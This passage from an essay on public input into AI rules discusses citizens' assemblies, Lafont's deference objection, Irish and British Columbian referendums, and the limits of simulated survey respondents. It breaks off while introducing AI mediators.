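- **The complete briefing.** This includes videos, the experts' names and their recorded answers, as well as any objections from the people who checked the materials.
- **Factual questions and alternative wordings.** The developer should choose the factual questions before the event and include facts that are awkward for each side. Giving random halves of both participants and controls different wordings would show whether deliberation makes the phrasing matter less.
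- **Anonymised individual answers, labelled by small group.** With these, outsiders could look for polarisation and count how many people switched sides. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, offer a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups.
- **Speaking time.** The developer should break this down by gender, education and other relevant traits within each group, because a panel-wide average can hide groups in which a few people did most of the talking.
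- **A later survey of participants and controls.** If opinions have reverted after several months, the developer should report this and ask people why they changed their minds again.
- **A repeat panel.** A second team should recruit new people and write its own briefing, but use the same questionnaire. With 500 people in each panel and opinion evenly split, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points, compared with 14 points for panels of 100. If the two panels differ by more than that, the developer should not treat either result as the public's considered view.

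## Whether a deliberating few can speak for everyone else

If two independent panels discuss the same rule and reach the same conclusion, the developer has good evidence of what the public would think after deliberating. But most of the public hasn't deliberated. In the earlier example, 58% of a panel began by opposing a chatbot that gives its own political views, and 56% ended up in favour. About 58% of the public are still opposed, and the developer has to explain to them why their chatbot will follow the panel's final view.

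### The filter and the mirror

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks the panel's change of mind gives outsiders no reason to accept its decision. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues against letting mini-publics make binding decisions. Mini-publics attract supporters because deliberation seems to filter out uninformed opinion and random selection seems to make the panel mirror the population. Lafont argues that neither feature can justify giving a panel power without undermining the case for the other.

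If the panel should decide because its judgements are better, it is unclear why it should resemble the public. Adding some foreign experts might improve its judgements further, and courts exclude biased jurors even though this makes juries less representative. If the argument implies that unfiltered public opinion deserves no special weight, it also undermines the case for elections.

Deliberation often changes panel members' views, so a panel that resembled the public at the start may not by the end. Outsiders who trust the panel because its members are like them cannot know whether they would have changed their minds too or stayed with the minority. Lafont calls accepting the result on this basis "blind deference".

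Of every 100 panel members, 58 opposed opinionated chatbots at the start. If the only members who switched were 14 who moved from opposing them to supporting them, then 44 of the 58 original opponents, or 76%, were still opposed at the end. An outsider who opposes opinionated chatbots, and who trusts the panel members who started out with the same view, should therefore expect to go on opposing them.

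The developer could let everybody vote on the panel's proposal. But as Lafont points out, voters who know nothing about the panel's discussions will decide based on their unfiltered opinions, and the benefit of deliberating is lost. She would rather use mini-publics to improve public debate, so that the panel has to persuade people with its reasons.

### Replies to the deference objection

Fishkin replies that the public need not defer blindly, because a well-run event reveals why participants changed their minds. His example is a 2011 poll on whether Japan should replace its state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29% once participants understood that they would bear the investment risk themselves. People who did not attend can consider that reason too.

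The Japanese case also differs from the chatbot example in how many people switched. At least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58%, must have dropped their support. An outsider who liked the plan therefore had some reason to think they would have changed their mind too. A developer could publish the share who switched for each starting opinion, so that outsiders could see how many people who started with their view changed their minds.

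Deference also comes in degrees. People rely only partly on the panel if they read its arguments, check them against another source and notice that a few natural opponents signed up. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference. Treating a panel as a source of information requires much less of people than obeying it.

Fishkin accepts that a deliberative poll is only second best, because it leaves most people out. He would prefer Deliberation Day, a national holiday that he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004, on which the government would pay citizens to deliberate in their own communities. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to defer to a deliberating few. Fishkin thinks online meetings with automated moderators would make this affordable. Such meetings would save money on venues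 and staff, but not on the payments to citizens. Paying 50 million British voters £75 each, half of what Climate Assembly UK paid per weekend, would cost £3.75 billion.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends mini-publics more directly. She points out that citizens already defer to elected legislators, whose deliberations most of them never follow. In her view, people chosen by lot can also be legitimate representatives if a majority has approved the system, everyone has an equal chance of serving, and outsiders can contribute. She would also combine assemblies with referendums.

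This is a good answer for a country that has voted to set up such a system, though it is weaker for an AI developer, whose users have not authorised anyone to represent them. Voters can also remove a legislator who ignores them, but they have no such power over a panel that breaks up after its last meeting.

### Whether public input prevents coercion

Giving the public a say in a chatbot's rules is supposed to keep one group from imposing its values on another. Steingrüber and Baum examine whether it can. They argue that the threat is usually coercion, meaning a restriction on what people can do, rather than authority, because an assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't command its user to do anything. Whoever wrote the rule would be coercing the user through the AI.

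For this to justify public input over rules written by experts, four claims have to be true:

- An AI's rules can coerce people.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it.

Whether an assistant that won't order meat coerces its users depends on whether they can use a different assistant or go to a shop. Steingrüber and Baum compare it to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as there are other shops. The assistant's case would be different if it became the standard way to shop. Whether experts or the public wrote the rules, a government could therefore prevent much of the coercion by making sure that people can choose among AIs with different values.

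The second and fourth claims face a rival method for handling moral disagreement. Experts could give each moral view a probability of being right and choose the action with the highest expected score:

expected choiceworthiness = sum of (probability of a view × that view's score for the action)

Suppose one view scores buying meat at −10 and refusing at 0, while another scores buying it at 2 and refusing at −3. If the first view has a probability of 30%, buying scores −1.6 and refusing −2.1, so the assistant should buy the meat. At 40%, the scores are −2.8 and −1.8, and it should refuse. The method gives an answer despite the uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities, and a small change in them can reverse the result.

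The third claim is hard to defend because any democratic procedure assumes some values from the start, such as that votes should count equally, and a person who rejects those values has no reason to accept the outcome. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They also worry that the rules everyone can agree on will be too minimal to guide an AI, and that adding more would bring back the coercion. Mini-publics make the claim even harder to defend, because the justification is supposed to come from giving all affected people a say, and a panel of 100 gives almost none of them a say.

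Supporters of public input could argue instead that it produces better rules. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always right. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. The theorem also requires a correct answer to exist, and Steingrüber and Baum note that this fits badly with the moral uncertainty that motivated asking the public. The same argument could also support a vote among experts.

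One proposal is to combine experts and the public, since neither may be enough alone, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against AIs that all share the same values. For instance, the public might list the reasons that matter, and experts might add missing ones or veto some. The veto needs limits, because experts who can strike out any reason they dislike effectively control the result.

### When everyone else votes

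Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters make the final decision on any amendment an assembly proposes. British Columbia, in Canada, held a referendum on a new voting system designed by a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly chosen members and a chair. The table compares the votes inside these bodies with the public votes that followed.

| Proposal | Vote in the assembly | Public vote | Outcome |
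|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland, 2015 | 79% in favour | 62% in favour | Passed |
| Lower minimum age for presidents, Ireland, 2015 | 50% in favour | 27% in favour | Failed |
| Repeal of the near-total abortion ban, Ireland, 2018 | 87% against keeping it unchanged | 66% in favour | Passed |
| New voting system, British Columbia, 2005 | 95% in favour | 58% in favour | Failed |
| Same voting system, British Columbia, 2009 | No new vote | 39% in favour | Failed |

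The body that considered marriage and the presidency was not purely a mini-public, since a third of its members were politicians. Even so, the public was less enthusiastic than the assembly in every case. An assembly's majority can therefore greatly overstate the support a proposal will get, even after a public campaign, though this doesn't show that the assemblies were wrong. A developer that trains on the size of a panel's majority should allow for this possible overstatement.

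The Irish assemblies, which are often credited with the success of the two reforms, probably helped politicians to take up divisive questions, but polls had shown majority support for same-sex marriage before the first of them met. The referendums gave both reforms the approval of voters at large, which no panel could have supplied.

The assembly's proposal won a majority of votes in 2005, both overall and in 77 of the 79 electoral districts, but it failed because British Columbia's government had required 60% support. In a second vote four years later, support was 19 points lower, and any trust the assembly had earned did not carry over. By then the assembly was no longer news, and both sides had public money for their campaigns.

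Governments can also change a proposal before the public sees it. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, with 68% voting against one and 74% against the other. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to support care, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to do so. The result therefore does not show what the public thought of the assembly's version.

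The French public never got to vote on the climate convention's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but when the convention delivered 149 of them in June 2020, he immediately rejected three, including the lower motorway speed limit, which most of the public also opposed, and a tax on large dividends. The government and parliament weakened other proposals, and a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution was dropped when the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. In early 2021, the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

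### What makes outsiders accept a decision

Political scientists who surveyed British Columbians around the 2005 vote found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Knowing that ordinary citizens had studied the question may have reassured them, though people who follow politics closely may also have already been keener on reform.

*Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of replies to Lafont's book of that name, describes an argument by André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg that outsiders' trust in a mini-public depends on the issue and on how strongly they feel about it. Someone with no firm opinion about how often a chatbot should mention that it is a bot may happily leave the matter to a panel, but may refuse to do so for abortion.

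The survey by Kalayci and colleagues suggests that whether people feel represented by someone depends more on shared opinions than on shared demographics. This strengthens Lafont's objection, because a member who changes their mind during the event may lose the similarity that made an outsider trust them.

People who lose a decision are the hardest to convince. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested one way to help them accept the outcome. They recruited 181 online workers and randomly varied whether each had a 45-minute interview with an AI and whether they explored a map of other people's views. The topics were the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers.

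The map placed each interviewed person according to how strongly an AI predicted they would support a proposal. Before seeing the decision, participants had to open the profiles of three people with different positions, and could hear them describe their experiences. Everyone in the experiment saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the map trusted the process more, considered it more legitimate and thought other participants more rational. The map did not consistently make them more curious or more willing to engage with people who disagreed, and it sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

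These decisions had no consequences, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to losing something that matters to them. Participants also voted on each proposal, which most chatbot users never get to do. A developer could use moving personal stories to make people comfortable with a bad rule, so it should check whether acceptance drops when the reasons are poor. Fulay and colleagues could test this by showing some participants a decision that the stories clearly don't support.

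### Proposals for AI assemblies

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposed that the public write a global constitution for AI in three stages. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

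Landemore starts with chatbots because they are fast and already have the users. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that is only about one person in eight worldwide, and she acknowledges that a document based on users' answers would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found many of 25 leading models gave answers that reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. Using models to summarise the public's answers could therefore distort them.

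Landemore's defence is that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. But those corrections came because the excluded people organised and won political rights. Users have no comparable way to amend a company's document, so her defence depends heavily on whether the slower stages ever take place. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, partly so that the companies don't own the process. The constitution would not be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

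In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, give an assembly a different role. They compare the race to build more powerful AI to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but anyone who doubts that the others will cooperate settles for less. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare, which a hunter can catch alone, is worth 3. Hunting the stag is then the better choice only if the chance that everyone else keeps hunting it is above 30%. For AI companies and governments, the stag is a slower and safer race, and the hare is a temporary lead.

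Landemore and Tang argue that cooperation requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They propose a global assembly independent of companies and states, because inspectors chosen by the companies can't reassure a rival government. Their proposal assumes that all the players would prefer a joint slowdown. If one of them values winning more, reassurance won't help. The assembly would also depend on technical inspectors for its facts.

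According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas earlier suggested that a global citizens' assembly should replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, also calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

However, a board has to deal with emergencies, and assemblies are badly suited to that. If an update makes a chatbot encourage users' delusions, engineers need to find the cause within hours, perhaps using details that would help an attacker, while an assembly takes weeks to convene and brief. Some advocates therefore argue that assemblies should settle values and acceptable levels of risk and leave technical incidents to specialists. An assembly could decide beforehand what a company may do in an emergency, such as withdrawing a model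 that people rely on, and judge afterwards whether the company stayed within those limits.

This is a sensible division, but an assembly that accepts a one-in-a-million risk is trusting whoever calculated the figure. Steingrüber and Baum's mix of experts and public would have the same problem. An assembly could reduce it by hearing from experts who disagree about the estimate.

Other critics think this approach leaves out too much of politics. Assemblies bring together individuals who are supposed to put their interests aside, reason for a few weekends and go home. In a democracy, people pursue their interests through parties, unions and campaigns that last for years. They accept defeat partly because they expect to negotiate again and might win next time.

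The American system for allocating donated kidneys shows an alternative to a weekend panel. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over the algorithm that ranks patients for transplants. They had different interests and nobody got everything they wanted, but most could accept the compromise. Because the groups kept meeting, they could respond to one another's proposals and object to changes, which a weekend panel could not have done.

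A decade is too long for a chatbot that its developer updates every few months, and organised groups can leave out people with little time or money. But a randomly selected panel could propose a rule, and lasting organisations, such as disability groups or teachers' unions, could monitor whether the developer follows it.

### After the assembly goes home

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly in May and June 2026 on how its government should use AI. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 29 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and received $500 each. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of residents as 40. Each recommendation needed 80% support, so with 29 people voting, six opponents could block it. The assembly still approved 35 of more than 50 proposals.

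Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI. They also called for an oversight board of experts, county staff and members of the public, which would outlast the assembly. Some members changed their views, including one who had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all and a software engineer who had come to help it use more.

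But the organisers controlled the question. Jessica Rhodes, a member, complained that they dismissed concerns about AI's environmental impact as off topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organisation that ran the assembly, replied that members had to focus on what the council had asked. A company that commissions a panel has the same power, and could ask how a chatbot should discuss politics without asking whether it should discuss politics at all.

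The county council doesn't have to adopt any of the assembly's recommendations. Council member Jared Mead told Sanford that it probably couldn't accept all of them, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. According to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, a HeraldNet editorial published before the assembly met, the organisers expected the council to say which proposals it would carry out and why. The organisers also arranged an independent evaluation.

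Companies can ignore the public more easily than an elected official like Mead can, because users can't vote out a chief executive. OpenAI kept the final say over the amendments from its own consultation. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, writes that the programme funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants but never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support.

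A developer that wants people to take its panel seriously could copy Snohomish and promise, before the first meeting, to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date. It could go further and commit to adopting any rule that falls within an agreed area and wins 80% support, unless independent experts find it dangerous. Publishing the panel's original wording next to the final rule would let its members and everyone who wasn't invited see what the developer changed.

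## Simulated respondents in place of real ones

Snohomish County paid its assembly members $500 each and needed three of their weekends. A company could instead have a language model answer as 10,000 different people and get the results the same day, at very little cost. Researchers call such answers silicon samples or synthetic surveys, and the imaginary people simulated respondents. A developer could use them to set an alignment target without asking any real people.

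### How to simulate a public

The simplest method is a prompt that lists demographic traits. The developer tells the model to answer as, say, a 67-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and goes to church every week, then asks it a survey question. A fuller version turns these traits into a short first-person life story. The most detailed version is a "digital twin", which imitates one real person based on their earlier survey answers or a long interview with them.

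To estimate the opinion of a whole country, the developer repeats this for many types of people and weights each type by its share of the population in the census. The simulated panel can therefore match the country perfectly on every trait the census records. But the model still has to estimate how many people of each type favour the rule. A close demographic match is easy to achieve this way, and it isn't evidence that the panel's opinions match the country's.

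### Early results and the case for simulation

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised simulated respondents in 2023. They wrote backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, predict how each of them had voted. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the correlations between predicted and actual votes as 0.90 to 0.94. However, the backstories included participants' party affiliation, which predicts most American votes on its own.

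In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans at length and built a digital twin of each. They scored each twin relative to how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone gives the same answers 80% of the time, a twin that matches that person's answers 68% of the time scores 68/80, or 85%. The twins' average score was about 85%, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025).

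A model can get a high matching score with little information about the individual. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" will match 80% of them without using any information about them. Correlation is a harder test because it measures whether the simulated twins of people who gave higher answers also give higher answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a set of 19 studies in which the correlation between twins and their originals averaged only about 0.2.

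Simulated respondents are attractive partly because surveying real people is expensive. The statistician Ambuj Tewari, in an article reprinted by The Conway Daily Sun, mentions a survey provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute questionnaire to 1,000 people. Simulated respondents also answer within minutes, never drop out, and can stand in for groups that are hard to recruit. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) adds that a researcher can copy one persona into both halves of an experiment, which is impossible with a person.

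Language models have also become good forecasters. The best recent ones predicted how Europeans would answer new questions to within three or four answers in 100. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) says he is confused that anyone thinks silicon samples are a good idea, but even he calls language models "excellent" at prediction. He points to work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which they forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy. A developer whose staff currently guess what the public wants could reasonably hope that a model would guess better.

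### Pew's test

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center compared its own polls with the answers of digital twins, the more detailed kind of simulated respondent. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins still did "a poor job" of estimating public opinion. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

The main results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both distortions could arise if a model usually gives the most common answer among people with a given profile. With such a model, if 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favoured a rule, nearly all the simulated Democrats would favour it and nearly all the simulated Republicans would oppose it. If 70%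 of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favoured it, almost everybody in the simulation would favour it.

Pew has a stake in this question. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, promises that "real people, not machines" answer its surveys, and that promise would have looked old-fashioned if the twins had done well. But Pew recruits people at random instead of letting them sign up, so its polls are a better benchmark than the online panels used in many other studies.

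Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to the views of liberal, well-educated people. A developer might consult the public on an alignment target partly to correct such a lean. Simulating the respondents could make that correction less reliable, because the method is less accurate for Republicans.

### Forecasting the midterms

Elections are a useful test because the result comes after the forecast, so it cannot have been in the model's training data. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, simulated voters in 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026. It created 1,000 personas per state and had one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models estimate how likely each was to vote for either party. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts, which date from five weeks before the election,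 with averages of ordinary polls from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Part of each error is a lean shared by all the races. Since the typical error is a root mean square, removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls. The polls therefore had both a smaller lean and a smaller remaining error, though not by much, and 14 races are too few to settle the matter. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it published a result in which a rival to its own product came fairly close.

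However, the simulation relied heavily on data from real people. Verasight adjusted its personas to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's figures for how many Americans support each party. No such figures exist for a question like whether a chatbot should use past conversations without telling the user.

Simulated voters also got the direction of most differences between groups right but underestimated their size, the opposite of what Pew found. They were least accurate for young people, independents, and people who had not voted in 2024. Party loyalty is a poor predictor of these groups' views, and it doesn't predict views on most questions about chatbots either.

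### The typical member of a group

Suchecki and Florès studied how simulated answers go wrong. They built a simulated respondent for each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, using that person's traits and values. They then used two fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to generate answers to 15 attitude questions that the real people had already answered.

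The simulated answers correlated with the answer expected from someone with the same profile at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. For real people, the correlation was only 0.44, because people with the same profile often disagree. The correlation between a simulated respondent's answers and those of the person it was built from was just 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. This is about what one would expect if the simulated answers reflected the profile and nothing else about the individual, since 0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26.

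The models estimated what such a person would probably say. This works for predicting an average but is bad for finding people whose views differ from it. A devout Catholic who wants chatbots to discuss abortion freely would probably be missing from the simulated sample, although her reasons might be the ones most worth hearing. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* describes survey options chosen by more than 5% of real respondents but fewer than 1% of simulated ones.

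Simulated averages for groups are not reliable either. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the US and Canada. The models' estimates for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. That is a demanding comparison, because somebody has to run the survey to know its average. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

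Some errors reverse a real difference between groups. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), six of eleven models portrayed Americans of Mexican origin as less likely than those of English origin to think that American ancestry matters for being truly American. The survey had found the opposite. A simpler statistical model trained on respondents' actual answers reversed none of the differences tested.

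Errors for different groups can cancel out in the total. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation of three American elections in which Claude's error for the electorate as a whole never exceeded 3.1 points. Yet it put men's support for the Democrats 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and women's 3.3 to 8.6 points too high.

For some aggregation methods, a simulation has to get more than total support right. Anthropic's group-aware consensus, for example, multiplies together a rule's support in each opinion group. The table shows what happens to rule A from the earlier example if a simulation gets its total support right but its support within each group wrong. The larger group has four fifths of the voters.

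| Rule A | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinions | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Differences flattened | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Differences exaggerated | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |

Rule B, with 65% support in both groups, scores 0.42 and should win. If the simulation understates the differences between the groups, rule A wins instead, and the results no longer show the smaller group's objection. Ratto found that models understate differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, so a developer can't fix this with a standard correction.

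### Why more answers don't help

A simulated sample can be as large as the developer likes. With 10,000 answers split evenly, the nominal margin of error is about 1 percentage point. But that margin applies only to answers drawn from the population, and simulated answers come from a model. Suppose 50% of the public favour a rule, but the model overstates support by 6 points. With 10,000 answers, the developer would report about 56%, give or take 1 point, and that range would almost certainly exclude the true figure. With 100 answers, the margin would be about 10 points, so the range would usually include it.

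A random sample of about 70 real people would also have a typical error of 6 points, so the 10,000 simulated answers contain roughly as much information as that sample. A real panel of volunteers is biased too, but its organisers can check it against a national survey. That check is less reliable for a simulation, because the survey's results may be in the model's training data.

Verasight raised the number of simulated people in a digital-twin system called THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, but the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, according to its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* If chance had caused the error, ten times as many respondents would have cut it to about 2.2 points. Newer models and live news didn't help either.

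The margin of error can also be too small because simulated people agree with one another too much. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested a class of language models that it calls decision models, and found that the spread of their answers was typically 0.24 to 0.59 of the human spread. The sample size needed for a given precision grows with the square of the spread, so an organiser who used these models to plan a real survey would recruit between a third and a seventeenth of the people required.

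Simulated respondents can answer consistently over time and still fail to match real people. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on their research centre's blog, summarises the results. When a model generated a batch of respondents from a single prompt, 59% of the consistency checks between waves succeeded. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it raised this to 86%, close to the 87% for real people. But agreement with the real people stayed below 50% in nearly all the simulated conditions.

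In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 23 of 31 models were at least as consistent as people who take the same survey twice. A developer who reran a simulation to confirm its answer would be checking only that the model still had the same bias.

### When models set the standard for models

These problems would affect any survey, but simulated respondents create another one for an alignment target. The target is meant to tell a model how to behave, yet a model's output would determine its content. Developers have already trained today's chatbots to avoid certain topics and prefer certain kinds of answer. If such a chatbot simulates the public, its simulated citizens may approve of those habits because the chatbot has them. The developer would then mistake this approval for public support and train the next model the same way.

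Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is, but it would be easy to test. A developer could ask a model to simulate the public's view of a new rule, such as never giving political opinions, then train the model on that rule and ask again. Since the real public's opinion would not have changed in the meantime, any rise in simulated support would come from the training.

The public could also start to resemble the simulation. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, raises this worry about political campaigns in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). If leaders learn what people think from AI and then repeat it to the public, the shared picture of public opinion rests on something artificial. A chatbot with a billion users could have the same effect more directly.

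Simulated respondents are also less reliable on new questions, because a model can only infer people's views from existing text. THESEUS came within about 2 points of real polls on President Trump's approval rating and on which party people wanted in Congress, both of which pollsters ask about constantly. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. Many questions about AI are new or obscure. For example, people have written very little about whether an AI agent should guess their cultural norms from their location.

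Even less evidence exists on views formed after deliberation, because so few people have deliberated about chatbots. Simulated discussions don't provide it. In Flechtner's experiments, AI agents' views diverged as they talked, while people's usually converge.

A developer may survey simulated respondents without meaning to. Online panels that anyone can join pay people for each survey, and an AI model can now fill in the answers. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could make $30,000 a month. AI developers and researchers have recruited participants online for several public exercises, and they should check that the participants are people.

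### Nobody was asked

Suppose a model made none of these errors and could predict the result of any survey perfectly. It is not obvious what would be missing under the fidelity standard. Opinion fidelity would be as high as in a survey of the whole population, and the developer would save a lot of money.

Recht distinguishes forecasts from measurements. An election forecast can use any method that works, including one that involves no voters. However accurate it is, we still hold the election, because the vote gives the winner the right to govern. A forecast may be enough if we consult the public only to find out what would satisfy it, but even a perfect forecast is not enough if we consult people because they are entitled to a say in rules that affect them.

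An ordinary survey doesn't give people much of a say either, since the company can ignore it. But real respondents can do things the organisers did not plan for. Participants in Anthropic's vote wrote and added 1,127 statements. Someone asked to take a survey can also refuse, complain that a question is loaded, or tell a newspaper that the company ignored the result. A simulated respondent can produce a complaint if the prompt allows it, but no real person made that complaint or can follow it up.

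The justification standard rules out simulation more clearly, because a model can only predict whether opponents would accept a target's reasons as relevant. Those predictions could help identify reasons to try on real opponents, but they would not show the people who lost that anyone had considered their case. AI representatives, which interview a real person before speaking for them, are less open to this objection because that person can correct them.

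### Uses that survive

Simulation is more useful when real people will answer the questions later, because it can help organisers decide which questions to include in the survey. For example, asking whether chatbots should be honest wastes space if everyone will agree that they should.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this in Baltimore. They built simulated respondents from 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, using each person's traits and answers to 258 questions. They then had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 questions that would be new in the 2026 survey, and registered the predictions before that survey began, so the model could not have seen the results.

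The table shows how well the model ranked the questions, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column shows how well one random half of the real respondents predicted the other half, which indicates how high a score the model could reasonably reach.

| What the questions were ranked by | Model | Half the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
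| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model could therefore help organisers spot questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, and some that would divide local groups. It was poor at predicting which questions would produce a wide spread of answers, though further training on an earlier survey improved this. Its low score for ideology is partly due to conservatives and liberals hardly differing on most of these local questions. But that also leaves the method untested on politically divisive issues, where a chatbot developer would most want to use it.

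Individual predictions were sometimes far off. The model predicted that 64% of people would have opened a window in the past day, but 37.5% had. An organiser should use such figures to decide what to ask and then discard them.

Simulated respondents can also help find problems with wording. A developer could give them two wordings of the same rule and, if the answers differ a lot, test both on real people. Before an assembly, the developer could have a model argue against the briefing materials from many points of view, to find objections the writers had missed. A false alarm does little harm in these uses. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, gives political parties similar advice in Karpas's interview. He accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for decisions that are risky or hard to reverse.

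Simulated answers can contribute to the final figure if a real survey keeps them in check. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, another reprint of Tewari's article, mentions that researchers are exploring such hybrids. One version interviews a random sample of people and simulates both them and everyone else:

estimate = real average + *b* × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for those interviewed)

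The number *b* sets how much the simulation counts. If the model overstates everyone's support by 6 points, both simulated averages are 6 points too high and the error cancels. The simulation corrects only for possible differences between the interviewed people and the rest.

How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between simulated and real answers. With the best choice of *b*, *n* interviews are as informative as about *n* / (1 − *r*²) interviews without simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini, which would make 1,000 interviews as informative as about 1,085. If better models raised the correlation to 0.7, the same 1,000 interviews would be as informative as about 1,960, and a developer could halve the cost of a survey while still interviewing real people.

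## AI mediators and representatives in deliberation

A survey records what people think before they discuss an issue, even if it combines real and simulated answers. Discussion takes much more of people's time, so researchers have tried giving parts of the work to language models. A model can act as a mediator and draft statements that everyone in a group might accept. It can also act as an AI representative, interviewing one person and then arguing for that person's views. Models can also play all the participants, so that no people take part.

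| Model's role | Who states the opinion | Who hears the counterarguments | Who approves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The person | The person | The person |
| Representative | The model, after an interview | The model, and the person if they read about it later | The person, if anyone asks |
| Every participant | The model | The model | Nobody |

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the best-known mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five whose members never talked to one another. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

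1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
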